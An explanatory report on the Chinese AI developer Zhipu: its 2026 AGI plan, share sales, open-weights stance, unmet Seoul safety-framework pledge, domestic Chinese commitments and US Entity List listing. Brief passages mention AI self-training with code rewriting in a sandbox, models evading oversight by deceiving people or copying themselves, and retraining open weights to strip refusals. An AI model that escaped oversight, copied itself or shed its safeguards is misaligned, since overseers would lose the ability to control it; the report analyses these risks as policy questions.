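The June results are good evidence that Zhipu had narrowed the gap in coding. They are weaker evidence about the overall gap that worried Tang in January, because a public leaderboard covers only models that outsiders can test. Tang pointed out in July that the most advanced foreign model was being held back from full release because of its risks. Zhipu has also fallen behind the schedule that Reuters gave in a report carried by RTHK, which had GLM-5.5 due in August. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that month, and its newest model in December was GLM-5.4.

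### The Touch High plan

Tang announced the Touch High plan on 11 July 2026 in a letter to staff titled "The giant wave has arrived". For two years, Zhipu would invest in the next stage of AGI rather than seek short-term income from applications. He named three mountains on the way to AGI, turned each into a research goal, and added safety governance as a fourth goal.

The first goal is long-horizon tasks, which means planning and carrying out work over weeks, months or even years. Tang's example was designing a new type of cancer drug, which the model would have to break down into thousands of smaller tasks by itself. The model would also need a new kind of memory to learn and remember throughout a project. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock exchange filing published two days after the letter, specifies tasks of more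 than ten thousand steps.

That is about 200 times the 50 steps that AutoGLM could manage in 2024, and the difficulty grows faster than the number of steps because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it would finish a 50-step task about 95% of the time but a 10,000-step task only about once in 22,000 attempts. Even at 99.99% per step, it would finish the longer task only 37% of the time. Models are unlikely to become reliable enough to avoid mistakes over 10,000 steps, so they have to notice their mistakes and recover.

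The second goal is autonomous agent systems. Tang imagined a society of thousands of agents with different skills and professional "personalities", which would debate, review each other's code and allocate resources around the clock. He had previously talked about one-person companies, where a single human directs many AI agents, but he now expected fully automated companies. 字母榜 noted that agents can duplicate work and reinforce each other's mistakes, and that someone or something still has to divide up the goal, grant permissions and check the results. If all the agents run on the same model, they probably share its blind spots, so an agent reviewing another's work may miss its errors.

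The third goal is full self-training, which Tang called the hardest and most tempting. He wants AI to write its own code, clean and generate its own training data, and train itself. One method is self-play, in which an AI sets itself problems, as in the earlier GLM-zero project, and another AI criticizes its answers. Zhipu would also let systems rewrite their own code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. The aim is that human engineers no longer limit how fast AI improves.

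Like other kinds of self-learning, self-play works best where a computer can check the answer. In other fields the critic may be wrong, and training would then teach the model to produce whatever the critic scores highly. Tang acknowledged that the method also uses more computing power to save people's time. Zhang had told Fang that Zhipu couldn't match the large internet groups in computing power, and Tang thought that leading foreign companies were planning clusters of one to two million chips largely so that models could train themselves. If Tang is right, Zhipu is pursuing a method that favors its rivals.

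This third goal is a form of recursive self-improvement. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling such self-improvement a critical path to AGI and also warning about human oversight.

Tang looked well past the three mountains. AI would next learn what "I" means, then human emotions and eventually consciousness, on the way to superintelligence. He supported this with a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. As he summarized its argument, superintelligence could emerge even if no single model ever exceeded human level, because growing computing power would allow more and more copies to run. If the number of AGI instances grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years, all able to share experience at no cost. (Tenfold growth for five years is a factor of 100,000, so the calculation starts from 1,000 instances.)

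The argument depends on how well work can be divided among many minds. Searching software for vulnerabilities is easy to divide, but developing a new theory of physics may not be, since a hundred million competent physicists could all miss the same idea. The argument also fits badly with Tang's definition of AGI, because the DeepMind scenario starts with machines at the level of one person, while Tang's AGI already equals all of humanity. The 100 million copies might only just reach what he calls AGI.

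The plan still has over a year and a half to run, so it's too early to say whether it has worked. Tang has kept to its themes. According to a report on his first class, he told students on his machine learning course at Tsinghua in September that the battle over chat was basically finished, and that the task now was to make models that remember, evolve and complete long tasks by themselves.

### Where the money goes

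Zhipu agreed to sell HK$31.4 billion of new shares on 9 July, two days before the letter. The company explained in *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026) that customer demand was growing rapidly and that it needed more capital for research, computing infrastructure, commercial expansion and its business abroad. It had already used over 93% of the money from its January flotation. The new shares went to at least six investors at about 13% below the previous day's price.

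The later filing, from 13 July, has the breakdown:

- About 55%, or HK$17.3 billion, is for research and development. This covers new GLM models, staff and computing power, including the repayment of loans that Zhipu took out to reserve computing power.
- About 15%, or HK$4.7 billion, is for business expansion, investments and acquisitions, with the stated objective of accelerating commercialization.
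- About 30%, or HK$9.4 billion, is for working capital and general purposes, such as sales, premises and paying off short-term debts.

The company listed all four of Tang's goals under research and development but didn't say how much each would get. The Touch High plan's budget is therefore an unknown part of HK$17.3 billion, not the full HK$31.4 billion. The HK$17.3 billion also has to cover the ordinary work of training and releasing new models.

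Zhipu expects to spend all of the money by the end of 2027. That comes to about HK$1.8 billion a month, more than twice as fast as it spent the money from its IPO.

### Tang's case for open AI

In the same letter, Tang argued that frontier AI should be open to everyone. He wrote that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and overseeing the technology in public, not from closing it off. He also argued that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be withdrawn at any time under a few rules. He was probably thinking of Anthropic's decision to cut off Fable and Mythos the month before, which he had called "deeply regrettable" on X.

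His most convincing argument is that openness reduces dependence. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines can keep using it whatever Zhipu or the US or Chinese government decides. Openness also lets independent researchers study the weights without asking permission.

Misuse is a much bigger problem for Tang's argument, because letting the public inspect a model does not let anyone supervise the people who use it. According to 字母榜, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long opposed open models because their developers can't trace abuse or withdraw a model after release. Tang didn't answer this objection in his letter, although he promised to help prevent the misuse of AI. The objection gets stronger as models improve. Tang's example of a long-horizon task was a model that searches continuously for software vulnerabilities, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders.

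The Chinese government may not agree with Tang either. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a then-recent Reuters report that officials in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. A company with state-backed shareholders takes some risk by arguing for openness, which is a reason to think Tang means it. But openness has also been very good for Zhipu, since free weights helped GLM-5.2 win users who might never have tried a closed Chinese model.

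In practice, Zhipu has been open with its model weights but less open elsewhere. On the day it released GLM-5.2, it also released ZCode 3.0, a coding tool restricted to its own model. In November it launched GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers but delayed releasing the weights for safety work.

### Research goal or sales pitch?

Tang says Zhipu has pursued AGI steadily since its founding. There is fairly good evidence that he held this goal long before the company had public shareholders to impress. His 2023 slides describe a five-year plan, which he dated to 2019, for models that can reason as well as store knowledge. Zhipu finished training GLM-130B in 2022, when its annual revenue was only RMB 57.4 million and ChatGPT had not yet made such models popular.

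Tang exaggerates this last point. He wrote in July that GLM-130B came a year and a half before ChatGPT became popular, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, only months after the model. He may have been counting from when work on the model began.

The claim about 2019 is also weaker than the rest, because the five-year plan is known only from those later slides and Zhang remembered the early days differently. He told Fang that in the period after its founding Zhipu was "still focused more on academic applications", and that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, convinced the team that large models might be a turning point. AGI may well have been the ambition from the beginning, but Zhipu adopted its present approach later, in response to OpenAI's work.

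Zhipu needs investors to believe in AGI. Its market value passed HK$880 billion (US$112 billion) in May, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). This was over a thousand times its 2025 revenue, so shareholders were paying almost entirely for expected growth. Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026), and it told Reuters in June that the proceeds would fund its pursuit of AGI.

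The timing of the July letter fits this reading. Knowledge Atlas announced on 7 July that it had completed the supervised preparation that Chinese regulators require before a Shanghai listing. On 8 July the first group of early shareholders became free to sell. The share sale came on 9 July and the letter on 11 July. 字母榜 thought that Tang had to steady confidence at that moment, and that he used the letter to tell people where the money would go.

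Zhipu's rivals made similar claims about AGI when they needed money. MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, raised about HK$16 billion in July, and its founder promised to take no salary until the company achieved AGI.

It's not clear that the letter supported the share price, if that was its purpose. Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) credited Zhipu's focus on human-level AI when its shares held up on 13 July. But *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that MiniMax's shares fell 17% that day, even though it had made its own AGI pledge days earlier. The success of GLM-5.2 is a likelier explanation for the difference. The letter also can't have directly persuaded the investors in the July share sale, because Zhipu signed the sale agreement two days before Tang sent the letter.

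Tang's remarks at AGI-Next are probably the best evidence of sincerity. Two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, he told the audience that China might not be catching up. A founder who cared only about the share price would not have said that.

Tang seems to have wanted AGI for years, but the date of the letter and some of its grander language also suit a company that was selling shares. The promise to forgo short-term income from applications is weak evidence of his sincerity, because Zhipu would lose little money by keeping it. The company makes most of its money by selling access to its models, which Tang didn't offer to give up. Coding is both its main business and its main route to AGI, so it hasn't yet had to choose between making money and pursuing AGI.

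## What did Zhipu promise in Seoul?

Zhipu promised to decide in advance how much danger from its models would be too much, to publish those limits by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the danger below them. It made this promise on 21 May 2024, when it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own limits.

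The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety that began six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only signatory from China.

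### The eight commitments

The companies agreed on three outcomes. They would manage the risks of their models effectively (commitments I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI) and be transparent with outsiders (VII and VIII). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| | What each company promised | What it decides for itself |
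| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Whether to assess it before and during training too, and whether to use outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie and how to measure them |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Which protections to use |
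| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model if protections can't bring the risk down | Whether the protections are good enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this | How much to spend |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources internally | Who is responsible, and how much is sufficient |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
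| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework | Whether they take part at all |

Under Commitment I, a company should consider both the model and the circumstances of its use, including foreseeable misuse and how well its protections work. This is especially relevant to Zhipu because one foreseeable misuse is that someone downloads Zhipu's open weights and retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The commitments don't mention open weights directly, only the unreleased weights that companies promise to protect from theft.

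Under Commitment II, the most detailed, a company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It can define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the protections in place or where people will use the model. Whatever it chooses, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The company should also take advice from trusted parties, including, where appropriate, its home government, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government.

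Under commitment VII, a company can withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government. Zhipu could therefore have given Chinese officials safety information that nobody else has seen. That might satisfy part of commitment VII, but not the promise to publish a framework.

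The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, separate from the numbered commitments and without a deadline. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behavior, and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The list also includes helping users recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publishing what models can do, what they can't and what people shouldn't use them for. A company could do many of these things well without writing a safety framework.

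### How a threshold works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals attack a power grid. It might set the threshold as the ability to break into a realistic copy of a power company's network without expert help. Before release, testers let the model try 100 times. If the model never gets past the first machine, the developer can release it and repeat the test on the next model. If it gets through 30 times, the developer has to add protections and show that they work.

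The protections a developer can use depend on how it releases the model. It can block requests and close accounts only on its own service. Before publishing the weights, it would have to remove the dangerous skill or find a way to make refusals survive retraining, which is much harder. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a paid service and above it as a free download. Zhipu offers both, so a useful framework would have to treat them separately.

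Setting the threshold early matters because of commercial pressure. By the time a developer sees the test results, it has paid for the training and customers are waiting, so it may be tempted to accept 30 break-ins out of 100. If it has already published a limit of five, it has to either hold the model back or explain publicly why it changed the limit. The Seoul text allows such changes as the science develops, if the company announces and explains them.

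The promise covers development as well as release, so in an extreme case a company would have to stop training a model. The development part is harder to apply because the company would need to estimate the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet, and under commitment I it only has to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". A company that chose to test only finished models would not learn that a model was too dangerous to develop until it had already developed it.

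### What is definite, and what is not

Zhipu's most definite promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave Zhipu almost nine months. Companies that already had a framework didn't need to write a new one.

The companies promised to publish a document containing thresholds, examples of intolerable situations and a procedure for stopping. Anyone can check whether a company has published one and whether it contains all three. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't be enough.

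The commitments don't guarantee that a company's thresholds will be any good. They don't define "severe" or "adequately mitigated", and the phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight numbered paragraphs. A company could set its threshold at a model able to kill a million people unaided, conclude every year that its models were far below it, and still meet the literal terms of the pledge.

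There was a reasonable case for leaving the thresholds open in 2024. Nobody knew how to measure most of these dangers well, and a limit that 16 companies and two governments had negotiated that spring might have looked silly within a year. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the emphasis on refining the approach alongside the science. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But the public can only do that if the companies publish their thresholds. Even a badly chosen threshold is useful, because critics can point out what is wrong with it.

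The commitments leave a bigger gap by applying only to "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leaders has no frontier models and so nothing to assess. Zhipu could have argued this in February 2025, when its models were probably behind the best American ones.

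It would have been a poor argument even then, because Zhipu had signed a pledge for developers of frontier models, and nothing in the text postpones the publication date until a company catches up. Cohere, Naver and G42 weren't leading the field either, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among the companies with published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has also drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. The argument became much weaker in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 ranked close to the best closed models.

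### What happens to a company that doesn't comply

The Seoul commitments contain no penalty for a company that breaks them, no inspector, and no procedure for complaints or expulsion. They also don't make anyone responsible for checking whether the promised safety frameworks exist.

The British government showed little interest at the time in making the commitments mandatory. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly reported that it had asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The question was fair. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

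Several supporters of the pledge saw it as a first step toward law. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed it but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The pledge itself has no penalties, though a company that broke such a law would face them.

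The remaining pressure on Zhipu is reputational. METR's list shows which signatories have published a framework, and in December 2025 it listed Zhipu as one of six that had not. The embarrassment is smaller because Zhipu shares it with five other companies, including Mistral, the best-known AI developer in Europe.

The Paris summit was the obvious occasion for governments to ask about the missing frameworks, but its emphasis had moved toward economic development. The Beijing-based organization Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that the summit failed to achieve concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. Britain, which had started the summits, and the United States declined to sign the final statement, but China signed it.

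### Zhipu is no longer the only Chinese signatory

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed the Seoul Commitments for less than nine months, though articles about it often call it the only one. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to the list, as MLex (2025) reported. Two were Chinese, MiniMax, which makes language models and chatbots that play characters, and 01.AI, a developer of open models founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The other two were American, the chipmaker Nvidia and Magic, a startup that works on automating programming.

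The additions came three days before the Paris summit, so on paper the new signatories had a long weekend to publish their frameworks.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories and is one of three among the current 20. The older description of it as the only Chinese signatory has probably lasted because of timing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, correctly used that description in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), which came out on 28 January, ten days before the list changed.

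No company seems to have joined or left since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed 16 original companies and four additions that December. As of June 2026, the update log on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no changes after 7 February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have never been on the list.

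### Why Zhipu signed

Zhipu has said very little about its Seoul pledge. Its main statement is a short quotation in the British announcement from its chief executive, Zhang Peng. He said that AGI could transform many parts of life, that this brought a responsibility to ensure safety, and that it was imperative to prioritize "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values".

This explains why a company might care about safety but not why Zhipu signed this pledge. Zhang didn't mention thresholds, the framework, the deadline or the possibility of holding a model back. Some other signatories were more specific that day. OpenAI pointed to the framework it already had, and Inflection AI's co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing his company's framework in France. Zhang chose to talk about alignment, which is one way of reducing risk, but the Seoul text mainly concerns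 what a company will do when such measures aren't enough.

Singer said the people who drew up the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he thought the low turnout didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He didn't name the companies or explain why only Zhipu had agreed by May.

Zhipu may have seen signing as a way to gain recognition abroad. The British government named Zhipu first when it announced the pledge, and made a point of having both of "the world's two biggest AI powers" represented. Zhipu was still small, so appearing beside Google and Microsoft was good publicity, and signing had no downside. But this is a guess about motive, and Zhang may also have meant what he said.

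Signing doesn't seem to have been awkward for Zhipu in China. Ya-Qin Zhang, who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, the university Zhipu grew out of, welcomed the pledge in the same announcement. So did Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher on AI ethics, who added that the commitments needed to be acted on, not only welcomed in principle. The state-owned China Daily reported Zhipu's participation matter-of-factly in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024) and gave no reason for it.

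### China did not sign the ministerial statement

Zhipu's promise was separate from anything the Chinese government agreed to. The summit produced two main agreements between governments, and China signed neither.

Leaders met online on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories. The organizers had invited China only to the next day's meeting of ministers, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

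China did attend that second meeting but was not part of the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. They gave two examples of abilities that could qualify: meaningfully helping non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, British officials wrote that China had taken part in the discussions on safety and that they looked forward to further engagement, but they gave no reason for its absence from the list of signatories.

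China wasn't refusing all such agreements, since it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before.

China's absence has a small practical consequence for Zhipu. Under commitment II, a company's thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that its home government has joined, and China, unlike the US, had not signed up to work on shared thresholds. But China belongs to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, both of which the ministers cited, so Zhipu had a clear starting point for at least one threshold. It could also write its own framework without its government's signature.

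### The pledge Chinese companies made at home

Seven months after Seoul, Zhipu signed a second set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to Concordia AI, 17 Chinese companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, though AGORA's archive gives the date as 1 December. The organizer was the AI Industry Alliance, a trade group with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the industry ministry's think tanks.

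The signatories, listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), included most of the country's important developers:

- Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, the younger language-model companies
- Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, 360 and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
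- the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, and China Mobile

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was notably absent from the list. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge are on it, but only Zhipu signed in Seoul first. MiniMax and 01.AI had already signed in China.

Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two pledges and concluded that the Seoul pledge had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Both include red-teaming, risk management throughout a model's life, openness about its limitations and research on safety. They differ mostly in what a company must do when it finds a serious danger.

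| | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no further detail |
| Holding back a model | Yes, if protections can't keep risk below the threshold | No such promise |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
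| Testing | Before deployment | Before every release or update |
| Open models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Security | Mainly protects unreleased weights | Separate commitments on data and on infrastructure |

The Chinese pledge is stricter than Seoul's in some respects. Zhipu, which has released a new model every two months, promised to have experts attack each one before release. The pledge also states that open models need protections of their own, but it doesn't describe any. A company could still follow the whole pledge, discover that its model was extremely dangerous, and release it anyway without clearly breaking a promise.

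Singer suggested an economic reason for the missing red lines. The Chinese government was worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, and it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Strict limits might have given the opposite impression.

The Chinese pledge has no binding enforcement either, but CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risks, citing the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. CAICT wanted the answers so that it could compile good practices for the industry, which it can do without the companies publishing anything themselves.

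A request from CAICT also carries more weight in China than a British web page does. Singer pointed out that China based its regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on the same alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including an earlier self-discipline pledge. A company that ignores a voluntary commitment may therefore later be required by law to follow it.

In Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and its partners presented an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and asks companies to assess and prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations. AI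 Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described the added emphasis on frontier risks as marginal.

The 2025 text also drops the companies' December 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and robots. It covers misuse by people but no longer mentions AI systems that might themselves be hard to control. It still sets no thresholds for intolerable risk and includes no promise to hold a model back, so Zhipu made those commitments only in Seoul.

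## Why did the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, and what followed?

The US government said it listed Zhipu because the company's AI research was helping to modernize China's military, but it published no evidence for this. The listing took effect on 16 January 2025, less than eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments and 25 days before its safety framework was due. The listing barred Zhipu from buying American chips without a license, but Zhipu had already stopped buying them, and its business has grown very quickly since.

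### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, runs the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides who goes on it. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

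To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to prove wrongdoing, disclose those facts, or invite comments before listing the company.

Suppliers need a license to send certain items to a listed company, and in Zhipu's case the requirement applies to everything subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content, and some foreign products that depend directly on American technology. A supplier therefore needs a license to send Zhipu even an ordinary American server, while shipments to other Chinese buyers require one mainly for sensitive items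 such as advanced chips.

Zhipu also faces a "presumption of denial", which means officials expect to refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Commerce is more lenient with some listed organizations. For example, it presumes that it will approve the least sensitive goods for India's listed nuclear facilities.

The listing restricts what Zhipu can receive. It doesn't freeze the company's money or stop people from doing business with it.

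| Action | Effect of the listing |
| --- | --- |
| A US company sells Zhipu a chip or software | Needs a license, which officials will probably refuse |
| A company in another country resells Zhipu an American chip | The same |
| A Chinese cloud company rents Zhipu computing time | No license needed as of late 2025, according to Zhipu |
| A customer pays to use a GLM model | Not restricted |
| An investor buys Zhipu's shares | Not restricted, though other US rules may apply |
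| Zhipu publishes a document | Not restricted |

### A one-sentence reason

The committee's decision appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It added 11 Chinese entities to the list. Ten were Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries, in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Three of the subsidiaries do not have "Zhipu" in their names: Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology and Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology. The eleventh, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, has no stated connection to Zhipu.

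Some reports give a larger total for the day. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* gives 25 Chinese entities, 11 of them linked to the chip designer Sophgo. The 11 must have come from a separate decision, since the one that covers Zhipu doesn't include Sophgo.

The committee gave a single reason for all ten Zhipu entities. It said they advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It didn't name a military customer, a contract, a project or a model. It was more specific about Keyi Hongyuan, which it accused of helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese factories. The committee may have had detailed intelligence on Zhipu that it couldn't publish, but outsiders can't check.

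The decision doesn't mention the Seoul pledge or the safety of Zhipu's models. Neither does the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025).

None of Zhipu's ten entries on the Entity List has a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the license requirement to more foreign-made products. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reported that Zhipu had received this designation, which seems to be wrong.

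### Evidence of state and military ties

Zhipu has close ties to the Chinese state. Local government funds have invested in it, and it shares a laboratory in Beijing with two leading public universities, Tsinghua and Peking. In 2022, a Beijing government agency that sets the city's science policy provided 11.4% of Zhipu's revenue. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) described this closeness to the government as having both benefits and drawbacks.

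There is much less public evidence of military ties. A slide in Tang Jie's ten-year plan listed exploring national security applications as a goal, but that could mean policing or censorship as well as defense, and it doesn't show that any contract existed.

When it prepared to go public, Zhipu described its five largest customers for each period from 2022 to mid-2025. They included telecommunications companies, a university, a courier company and a maker of supercomputers, but none that it identified as military. This doesn't settle the question, because Zhipu withheld the customers' names and the top five accounted for only 40% to 62% of revenue. Some of the others were software firms that install systems for their own clients.

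Zhipu's open weights also complicate the accusation, because anyone, including the Chinese military, can download a GLM model without the company's help or knowledge. If publishing a strong model counted as advancing military modernization, the accusation would also apply to every other company that does so, including American ones. The committee presumably meant something more direct, but its one sentence doesn't make that clear.

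### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu responded in a statement on 15 January, the day Washington announced the decision. The company strongly opposed the listing and said it "lacks factual basis", according to Geopolitechs, which translated the statement in full. Zhipu also said the listing wouldn't materially affect its business, because it had its own technology for every stage of building large models. It promised to keep competing internationally while "adhering to the highest safety standards".

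In its statement, Zhipu rejected the decision as a whole but never mentioned the military, although denying that it worked for the armed forces would have been the most direct answer. It didn't mention the Seoul pledge either, though it was then the only Chinese signatory and might have gained some sympathy abroad by saying so.

Zhipu's reason for expecting little harm, that it owns the technology behind GLM, was also rather weak. Owning the technology doesn't help if Zhipu can't get enough chips to train GLM, and it doesn't make chips.

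### Did the listing hurt the business?

Zhipu told investors in late 2025 that it had legally bought computers with American AI chips, but hadn't bought anything subject to the US regulations since August 2023, 17 months before it was put on the Entity List. After the listing, it stopped buying AI chips altogether and rented computing power from Chinese cloud companies.

Zhipu seems to have still been able to rent computing power after it was added to the Entity List. Its five largest suppliers in the first half of 2025 all provided computing services, and it bought RMB 780 million of services from them. That is over three-quarters of what it paid the computing-service companies among its top five suppliers in all of 2024. Zhipu also told investors that no major investor, customer or supplier had left because of the Entity List designation.

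Sales abroad increased too. Zhipu's revenue from installing models on customers' hardware in Southeast Asia rose from RMB 1.1 million in 2024 to RMB 17.9 million in the first half of 2025, all of it from one Malaysian telecommunications company. Total revenue kept growing fast, and 17 months after the listing, GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models on public benchmarks.

Zhipu's prediction was right about sales but looks less accurate about research. In 2026 its managers said that about 100,000 Chinese-made chips were running its models for customers, but that training was suffering because the company had to use a mixture of hardware. Mixed hardware matters less for serving customers because each request can go to a different machine. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange results, so a slow group can hold up the rest, and engineers have to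 adapt their software to each type of chip.

Much of this difficulty would exist without the listing. Since October 2022, the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, including companies not on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, the South African technology site TechCentral noted that the earlier bans already limited Zhipu's access to the best hardware.

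The listing would do more harm if Washington relaxed these general controls. Zhipu's competitors could then buy better American chips, while Zhipu would still need a license that officials expect to refuse. Zhipu told investors that its forecast of no material harm assumed no expansion of the American restrictions. Because it relies on rented computing, it is vulnerable to any rule that covers cloud services.

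Being on the Entity List hasn't stopped Zhipu from raising money. It sold all the shares it offered in July 2026, though at the bottom of the price range reported in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

### Where things stand in December 2026

Zhipu is probably still on the Entity List. *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a record compiled from official screening lists, showed the company on the American list and on a Taiwanese one on 29 April 2026. As of late 2025, Zhipu hadn't applied for removal but had told investors it intended to. Its new legal name doesn't affect its status.

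Several other American measures have affected Zhipu or companies close to it, including an outbound investment rule that has limited American investment in some Chinese technology companies since January 2025. Knowledge Atlas closed its flotation to American investors, including anyone who counts as a US person under that rule. Six months later it opened its July share sale to large American institutions, probably because the rule exempts shares that already trade publicly.

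In September 2025 Washington also tried to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Until then, an unlisted Zhipu subsidiary could buy American goods as long as it didn't pass them on to a listed one. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes a new rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. The US suspended the rule for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. Whether it now covers Zhipu's unlisted subsidiaries depends on what Washington did when the suspension ended.

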